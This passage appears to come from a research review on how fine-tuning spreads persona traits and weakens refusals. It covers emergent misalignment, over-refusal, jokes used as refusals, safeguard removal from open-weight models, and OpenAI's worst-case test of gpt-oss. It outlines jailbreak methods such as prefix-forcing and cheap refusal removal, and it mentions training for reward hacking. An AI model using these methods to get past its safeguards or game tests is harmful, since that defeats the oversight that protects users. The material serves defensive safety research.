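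Language models wrote most of the datasets in these experiments, so it is also unclear how often ordinary human writing would cause the problem. Vetter and colleagues found that web documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, while question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did. But Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human answers from a chemistry forum. The lowest-rated answers had the larger effect, but the highest-rated ones also caused some misalignment, so bad advice may not be the only cause.

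### A straight line between topics

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trained trait carries over to a new topic. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has no attention layers.

They trained two personas separately. The unsafe persona gave dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The sycophantic persona endorsed users' mistakes about either law or medicine. In one example, it agreed that a company should answer a competitor's legal threat by sending over all its confidential information.

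The researchers trained each model many times with different settings. After each run, another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged what share of answers showed the trait on the trained topic and on new ones. They then applied the probit transform, which converts a rate p into

z = Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates would otherwise bunch up. After it, the results for each pair of topics lay close to a straight line:

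Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

The intercept α sets the new topic's rate when the trained topic's rate is 50%. The slope β sets how fast the new topic's rate rises as the trained topic's rate rises.

Suppose the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.63. If the model gives unsafe answers to 50% of questions on the trained topic, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0 = −0.5, which converts back to 31% unsafe answers on the new topic. If it gives unsafe answers to 80%, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.84 = 0.03, which converts to 51% on the new topic.

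Roughly the same line fitted all five models. Its R² was 0.97 for training on medicine and testing on do-it-yourself repairs, and about 0.9 or more for the other pairs in the main results. The fit is close partly because the learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Some runs learned almost nothing and others learned the trait almost completely, so how often the trait appeared in the training and test domains was bound to rise together. The similar slopes across model families are more surprising. One exception was OLMo, which had a slope of 0.16 for training on sports and testing on medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

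The choice of judge greatly affected the rates but had little effect on the slope. Of about 547,000 answers, 25.4% counted as unsafe under the researchers' own marking instructions, but only 4.3% did under the stricter ones from Betley and colleagues. The slope from medicine to repairs stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 in all three judging set-ups. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when their findings on how the trait spreads agree.

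### What changes the slope

Learning rate, weight decay and training time mostly move a model along the same line relating the trait's strength on new topics to its strength on the trained topic. They limit the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait on the trained topic. In the larger Qwen model, neither changing the weight decay nor switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 shifted the line's slope by more than 0.13.

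This seems to conflict with Gulati and Raval's finding that misalignment rises with LoRA rank. Their model scored about 1 on text-only questions at rank 8 and 41 at rank 128. But the higher-rank adapter may have learned the racist answers more thoroughly, which would move the model further along the line without making it steeper.

The choice of layers made more difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe behaviour, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics. From medicine to repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. To illustrate the difference, the table shows rates calculated from these slopes, not measured, using the assumed intercept of −0.5 for both lines.

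| Rate on trained topic | New topic, slope 0.63 | New topic, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

The lower slope helps only when the model shows the trait often on the trained topic. The lines also differ in their intercepts, so the researchers compared pairs of runs with nearly equal rates on the trained topic. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate on new topics by a median of 2 percentage points. In pairs where both runs gave unsafe answers to at least half the questions on the trained topic, the median reduction was 28 points.

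The researchers don't know why later layers behave differently. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe behaviour, but steering showed no similar trend in slope, so the best layers for steering a trait may not be the best ones for training it.

Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another, whichever layers the researchers trained. A model that endorsed 80% of users' mistakes about law would endorse roughly 80% of their mistakes about finance. The researchers suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice does.

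The wording of the questions may also contribute to the spread. In both of the paper's training examples, the user gives a name and then a mistaken view beginning with "I believe". If questions on the other topics open the same way, they resemble the training data, and that kind of resemblance also made emergent misalignment stronger. Testing the models on mistakes phrased in other ways would show how much of the spread depends on the format.

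### Predicting the spread

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the line works for a new model by fitting it to four models and using it to predict the fifth. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the fifth model's average every time. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe behaviour. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe behaviour had a negative R², meaning the line predicted less accurately than the average.

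Developers can use a prediction with an error of 10 points to see that about half of a model's answers on a new topic may be unsafe, but not to show that a model is safe, because a predicted unsafe rate of 3% could easily be 13%.

To predict a model's behaviour on the other topic from the line, a developer must first train the model and measure the trait on the trained topic. The developer also needs results from other models on the same two topics. A developer who has those results can also use the line before training, with a target rate in place of the measured one. With the illustrative values above, aiming for 80% on one topic would mean accepting about 51% on the other.

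Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang and colleagues recorded its activations on each test question. These activations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers were after fine-tuning. This helps identify the questions most likely to get harmful answers, but much of the variation depends on the training data.

A short trial run can also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

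### Whether playfulness would spread the same way

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test playfulness, and the two personas they tested spread so differently that we can't safely predict from either how a third would spread. Humour might spread as widely as sycophancy, since a joking manner can fit any subject. Alternatively, a model trained on jokes about cooking might learn to joke only when asked about cooking.

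Training also appears to affect traits separately. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SFT weakened OLMo 3's impolite persona, while its evil and sycophantic personas did not weaken until DPO. Results for unsafe behaviour may therefore not hold for humour.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of how far a playful trait spreads. In a case at OpenAI, training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins in unsuitable conversations.

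The researchers recreated this by training Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to use the word "goblin" in every answer. They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others, so the study measures spread between prompts rather than between topics. They did the same for sycophancy, brief reasoning and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

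Narrowness is a behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. With a playful training prompt, this gap was 62 percentage points for goblins, 26 for sycophancy and 19 for reward hacking. The goblin habit thus stayed largely tied to the playful prompt. The other two behaviours may have spread further, although a small gap can also mean that the model barely learned the behaviour.

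Zhao and colleagues could partly predict the spread before training. For each system prompt, they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average with no added prompt. The greater this distance, the narrower the behaviour was after training, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. They suggest that all of a model's personas share a default persona, and that training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared part, so the behaviour appears everywhere.

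To test this explanation, they first trained the model to answer web text under the playful prompt as it would with no prompt. They then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt, and the gap was 6 points instead of 26. For goblins, the gap was 51 points instead of 62.

A developer who wants to switch playfulness on and off should therefore train it under a distinctive system prompt. For a model that is always playful, training without a special prompt should work better. Maiya and colleagues did this when they removed the constitution from their training examples. But their training prompts covered many subjects, so their results don't show whether humour taught on one subject would spread to others. Someone could test this by training a model on jokes about cooking and then asking it about tax and bereavement.

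### Whether truthfulness transfers

Spread is useful when the trait is good. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. They trained another copy on false answers. As controls, they trained copies on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, a set of search queries. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, as marked by an automatic judge in the first column and by the researchers in the second.

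| Training | TruthfulQA | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 49.2 |

The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, so the model could not have learned their answers from the examples. Truthfulness also rose when the researchers left whole categories, such as health, law and science, out of training. They conclude that the model had learned during pretraining to imitate truthful sources as a group, and that fine-tuning made it do so more often.

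A simpler explanation is that the model learned the style of the test. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer. The effect of training on false answers transferred more clearly to the other set of misconceptions, lowering the score by 23 points, while training on true answers raised it by only 5, well within the margin of error.

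Mukherjee and colleagues provide some evidence about accuracy, though not truthfulness. They trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Its scores on the new material again followed roughly straight lines after the probit transform, and training the early layers gave the steepest slopes. But the answers were in the passages, so this result is weak evidence about recall or resistance to misconceptions.

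More recent research suggests that truthfulness is partly general and partly specific to the situation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at detecting sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together also detected sycophantic lying.

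If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, training on true facts may do little to stop a model from agreeing with a mistaken user. The training data would also need examples in which the model politely disagrees. The study did not test this because it examined existing models without fine-tuning them.

Experiments on honesty training also need a control with ordinary conversations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on several datasets meant to make them more honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, also gave high honesty scores. When the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, most of the gain disappeared. The improvement may therefore have come from copying the views of the model that wrote the original answers rather than from learning to be honest.

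## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can remove many of a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Much of the research uses Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After training on these, a model that used to decline almost every harmful request may fulfil a third or more of such requests. This differs from emergent misalignment, which comes from training on examples of bad behaviour such as insecure code.

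Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened the safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples did. They gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students and assumes the original safeguards will survive. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful might make it worse at avoiding harm.

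### How much newer models lose

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, from 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Three of the datasets contained general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and a programming version of Alpaca), and two contained school mathematics problems or medical exam questions. The table shows what percentage of 288 harmful requests the models fulfilled, according to a judge model. The ranges cover LoRA runs on 1,600 examples each.

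| Model | Before training | After general instructions | After mathematics or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 34–59 | 0–1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 23–34 | 1–4 |
| Ministral 8B | 24 | 46–92 | 22–28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 10–24 | 2–6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1 | 7–48 | 0–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | 10–36 | 1–2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 13–22 | 0–1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1 | 11–22 | 0–3 |

Fine-tuning on general instructions raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 63 of 72 LoRA runs. Fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions usually had little effect, but mathematics raised OLMo's compliance from 1% to between 24% and 36%. Full fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and Llama's compliance reached 54% to 84%.

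The result also depends on the random seed. Three otherwise identical runs of Qwen3 14B on the programming instructions ended at 10%, 13% and 36%. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore needs to test its refusals again.

Much less data can also weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5 7B. Extra refusal training beforehand gave little protection. Two versions of Llama with such training complied with no harmful requests at first, but with 86% and 60% after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also harmed other abilities. The standard Llama model's MMLU score fell from 69% to 55%, although the researchers describe this kind of damage as limited.

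Other studies don't fully agree on which data is risky. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a cleaned version of Alpaca barely affected Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers to AdvBench requests averaged 1.13 on a scale of harm from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. But in *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 31% of harmful requests after training on mathematics. *DataRx* used more than four times as many examples as Cao and colleagues did and trained more of the weights. The subject of the training data therefore only roughly predicts the risk.

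### What the model still recognizes

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained probes to separate the two using each original model's activations, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions.

They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token after it, just before the model begins its answer. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 models. Just before the answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other models.

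For example, the researchers scored a request for instructions on robbing a bank on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model gave instructions, while after training on mathematics, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

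This is good evidence against simple forgetting, but a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probes may also have relied partly on differences in style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

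### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The model then usually continues as it started, whether with an apology or with help. If so, supplying the opening words should restore many refusals. Guo and colleagues tried this on the two Llama versions with extra refusal training. Starting each answer with an apology cut compliance from 86% to 35% in one and from 60% to 2% in the other. An apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so the models must still have had some of that knowledge. But starting every answer this way would probably make a model refuse harmless requests too.

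Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model's weights. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals and science answers were to small changes in the weights. On average, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose about 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers.

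They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the problem began, because the last layer's output almost directly determines the next word. Replacing it would restore the refusal even if the problem had started much earlier.

A third proposal, "elasticity", is that models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more data than safety training. This could explain why a little fine-tuning weakens refusals so much. But if elasticity were the only cause, any further training should weaken refusals, and Cao and colleagues found exceptions. Training on medical questions lowered Gemma's compliance from 7% to between 2% and 4%.

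Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, propose that ordinary examples gradually push a model's weights in an unsafe direction. They defined this direction as the difference between the model's original weights and those of a copy trained on unsafe answers. They defined a safe direction similarly, using a copy trained to prefer safe answers. As they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca or Dolly, the weights moved steadily in the unsafe direction and hardly at all in the safe one. However, they trained the unsafe copy with SFT and the safe copy with DPO, so some of the movement may reflect what any SFT does to a model, whether or not the examples are safe.

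Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three models on harmless requests that the models were already inclined to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A moderation model flagged none of the examples. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on its training requests fell from 34% to 2%, and the change carried over to harmful requests. On AdvBench, the three models' average harm scores were 2.1 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples. Training on openly harmful answers gave scores of 4.6 to 4.7.

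A developer could cause this by accident while trying to stop a model from refusing innocent questions, if they trained it only on those questions paired with good answers. The same model refused 3.0% of ordinary harmless requests before the training and 3.5% afterwards, so a test without harmful requests would have missed the problem.

These explanations can each be partly true. Ordinary examples may push the weights in an unsafe direction, and the effect may appear mainly in the opening words of an answer. But the explanations suggest different precautions: choosing examples carefully, adding refusals, or limiting how far the weights move.

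### Why warmth training left refusals intact

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models still refused after SFT on everyday conversations, but about a sixth of those conversations were refusals. The datasets that weakened refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments contained no refusals.

The refusals included in the warmth study probably helped, but the study didn't test training without them. Its learning rate, a twentieth of the one Cao and colleagues used, may also have helped, though a low rate alone doesn't guarantee safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a rate half as high as the warmth study's, and Qwen3 8B still became much less safe over ten passes through 5,000 Dolly examples. The warmth study's training was much shorter, which may also have mattered.

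For a playful model, the obvious precaution is to include refusals in the playful voice in the training data, so that the model doesn't learn that being in character means always helping. A factual training set needs refusals too, since examples of admitting ignorance may not preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests. No study described here has compared playful or factual training with and without refusals.

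### Choosing safer training examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used their safe and unsafe directions to give every training example a risk score. The score is higher if one training step on the example would move the weights more in the unsafe direction than in the safe one. They then trained separate models on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest.

Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 71% of harmful questions after training on the riskiest Dolly set and 3% after training on the safest. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 80% and 5%. The scores calculated on Qwen3 8B also worked for Qwen3 32B, which gave 29% unsafe answers after the riskiest set and 2% after the safest. A developer could therefore score the data on a small model before training a larger one.

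The main cost is preparation, since the method needs two specially trained reference models, one of them unsafe. Filtering could also remove useful examples.

Choosing training examples that least resemble harmful data may not be enough to preserve refusals when training changes all the weights. Guo and colleagues used an earlier method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose training effect least resembled that of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on these still raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests to 53%, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. Examples picked by a second method raised it to 67%.

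### Adding refusals to the training data

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites research by Bianchi and colleagues in which training data containing about 5% refusals was often enough for models to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

The quality of the added safety examples matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, translation and programming, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They took the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

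| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding nothing, which the researchers blame on noisy examples. Their method, DataRx, keeps only examples in which a harmful request gets a refusal. It then compares the model's activations for that refusal with its activations for its own answer to the same request, and picks the examples where the two differ most. In effect, these are examples of requests that the model doesn't yet refuse properly.

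Much of the improvement comes from checking that the examples are refusals. Another method in the comparison kept only refusals and balanced them across types of harm. With this method and BeaverTails, 27.9% of Llama's answers were unsafe, less than half the rate for random examples but still worse than adding no examples.

Adding safety examples generally changed task accuracy by no more than about 2%. Safety examples can also restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues restored full refusal with 10 safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, although one model lost nearly 11 points on a reading test.

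### Limiting how far the weights move

LoRA preserves refusals well with little training data, but less reliably with more. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Guo and colleagues' models fulfilled after training on Alpaca.

| Model and method | Before training | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | – | 2.4 | 44.8 |
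| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | – | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA also preserved more general ability, with Llama scoring 68% on MMLU after 100 examples, compared with 55% after full fine-tuning. Another method, which looks for weights that small changes are less likely to disrupt, helped much less, leaving Llama's compliance at 63% after 100 examples.

A lower learning rate is another option. Zhang and colleagues found that a rate ten times higher caused much larger safety losses in all three of their models. But the higher rate usually gave better results on the task, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may choose it.

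Testing early in fine-tuning can catch problems before training ends. In Cao and colleagues' runs that weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests had typically risen by 9 points after an eighth of the training and by 22 points at the end. A company that hosts its own model could also flag harmful requests by running a probe on the model's activations at the end of each request, since harmfulness could still be detected there after fine-tuning.

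### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a computer process because the question contains the word "kill". XSTest, a common test for this problem, is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, models that gave fewer unsafe answers generally refused more of these prompts.

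Adding harmless requests to the safety data reduces unnecessary refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless prompts when its safety training used only harmful requests. When the researchers added an equal number of harmless requests worded like attempts to trick the model, it refused 14% to 17% of the plain harmless prompts, but the success rate of attacks rose from 2% to 3% up to 5% to 8%.

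Harmless examples work best when they resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless ones based on wording from the harmful training requests. The much smaller set gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal. In one RL experiment with Alpaca, the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 10% to 67%. If the training data contains refusals only for alarming requests and help only for bland ones, the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

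These experiments also suggest how to correct over-refusal without the side effect that Wang, Hu and colleagues found. Their training data contained only helpful answers to requests the model was inclined to refuse. Adding similar-sounding harmful requests, paired with refusals, would show the model which requests to answer and which to refuse.

### Answering harmful requests with a joke

In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to harmful requests with harmless jokes instead of stock refusals. If a model's safety depends on its first few words, an attacker can bypass it by making the model start with an agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial". A joke can start that way and still be harmless. In one example, the trained model follows such an opening with instructions for teaching squirrels to dance.

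In the training data, the preferred answer was a joke for 200 harmful requests and a normal reply for 200 ordinary ones. The researchers used LoRA and a preference-training method related to DPO. On 100 harmful test requests, the share of safe answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 97% to 100%. After training, 95% of its answers contained a joke, and outright refusals fell from 96% to 2%.

HumorReject's benefit was much larger under attack. Across five attacks that force or encourage the model to start its answer by agreeing, the average share of safe answers rose from 63% to 99% in Llama and from 7% to 97% in Mistral 7B. Across three attacks that disguise the request, it rose from 41% to 84% in Llama and from 21% to 96% in Mistral. Against these disguised requests, an existing defence called Circuit Breaker did better than HumorReject in Llama (89%) but worse in Mistral (90%).

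Over-refusal hardly increased. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 95.2% to 94.8%, and Mistral's fell from 97.2% to 94.0%. Two other defences cut Llama's share to 72% and 60%. Neither model's MMLU score fell.

Half of the test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful training requests, so the results may be somewhat too favourable. Wu and colleagues tested attacks on the finished models but did not test whether the behaviour survives further fine-tuning. A joke is also a poor response to some requests, such as one from a person thinking about self-harm.

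HumorReject models are also not playful in general, since they were trained to answer ordinary requests normally, but their results show how some safety tests could misjudge playful models. Some studies count an answer as harmful if it contains no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the HumorReject version of Llama would fail almost every test, even though the judge found all its answers safe. Developers need to check whether a playful model's answer gives harmful help, not just whether it contains a refusal phrase.

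## Deliberate removal of safeguards and the decision to release weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals on purpose. Because refusals are fragile, this takes far less money and skill than building a model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion weights from Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), at about $1,200. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes that people who run a model themselves can get around even safeguards that resist hostile prompts. The developer can't recall or patch their copies.

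### Models shared without refusals

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 such models in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts the number at about 600 in 2024, so it has grown roughly tenfold. These counts rely on the labels that uploaders choose, and they don't show how many people use the models or how completely each one has lost its refusals. For example, the maker of one altered version of GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

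Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or write malicious code. A model that doesn't refuse requests might do all of these things even if it wasn't designed for any of them. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. Similar models remained, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

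Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Security testers have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to distributing the modified models to everyone.

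### Willingness and ability

Removing refusals changes what a model will attempt, but it doesn't teach the model anything. A weak model may still give a criminal nothing beyond what a search engine offers, while a capable one may be dangerous as soon as its refusals are removed, even if it previously refused everything. The number of refusals on AdvBench is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an open-weight model could do.

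Tampering can also damage a model's abilities. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen3 8B to give the most harmful answers possible, without requiring it to keep its other skills. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. The advice from such a model may be useless even though the model looks very dangerous on a test of compliance.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

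Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who had technical experts, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused but kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They then used RL to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with OpenAI's closed-weight model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

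OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both fields, so a model weaker than o3 would also be below it.

The training made a large difference in biology, partly because it removed refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. But it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The trained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

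In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. All versions scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, no model succeeded without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the specially trained model was below High in both fields, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the version it planned to release.

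This is a much stronger test than measuring refusals in the released model, but it has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues had little specialist training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might make the model more capable than they did. They did not train rival open-weight models the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI also designed the test and decided whether its own product had passed.

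The researchers acknowledge another problem with comparing a new model with existing ones. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, while the series as a whole passes a dangerous level. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit.

### How far open models have advanced since

OpenAI's reassuring result applies to one model from August 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government centre CAISI, judges that model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The research organization Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and private models since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap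 for cybersecurity alone.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. As Vonk reports, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, of taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview on 6% and the earlier GLM-5.2 on none.

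Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But other organizations have also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

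The newest private models still have an advantage. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but was well behind at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

The damage these abilities have caused is less clear. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays Lambert's point that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

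These recent results concern cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI already treated its private product ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. If open models trail private ones by less than a year in biology too, some may now have reached that level. Confirming this would take a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### Training models to resist tampering

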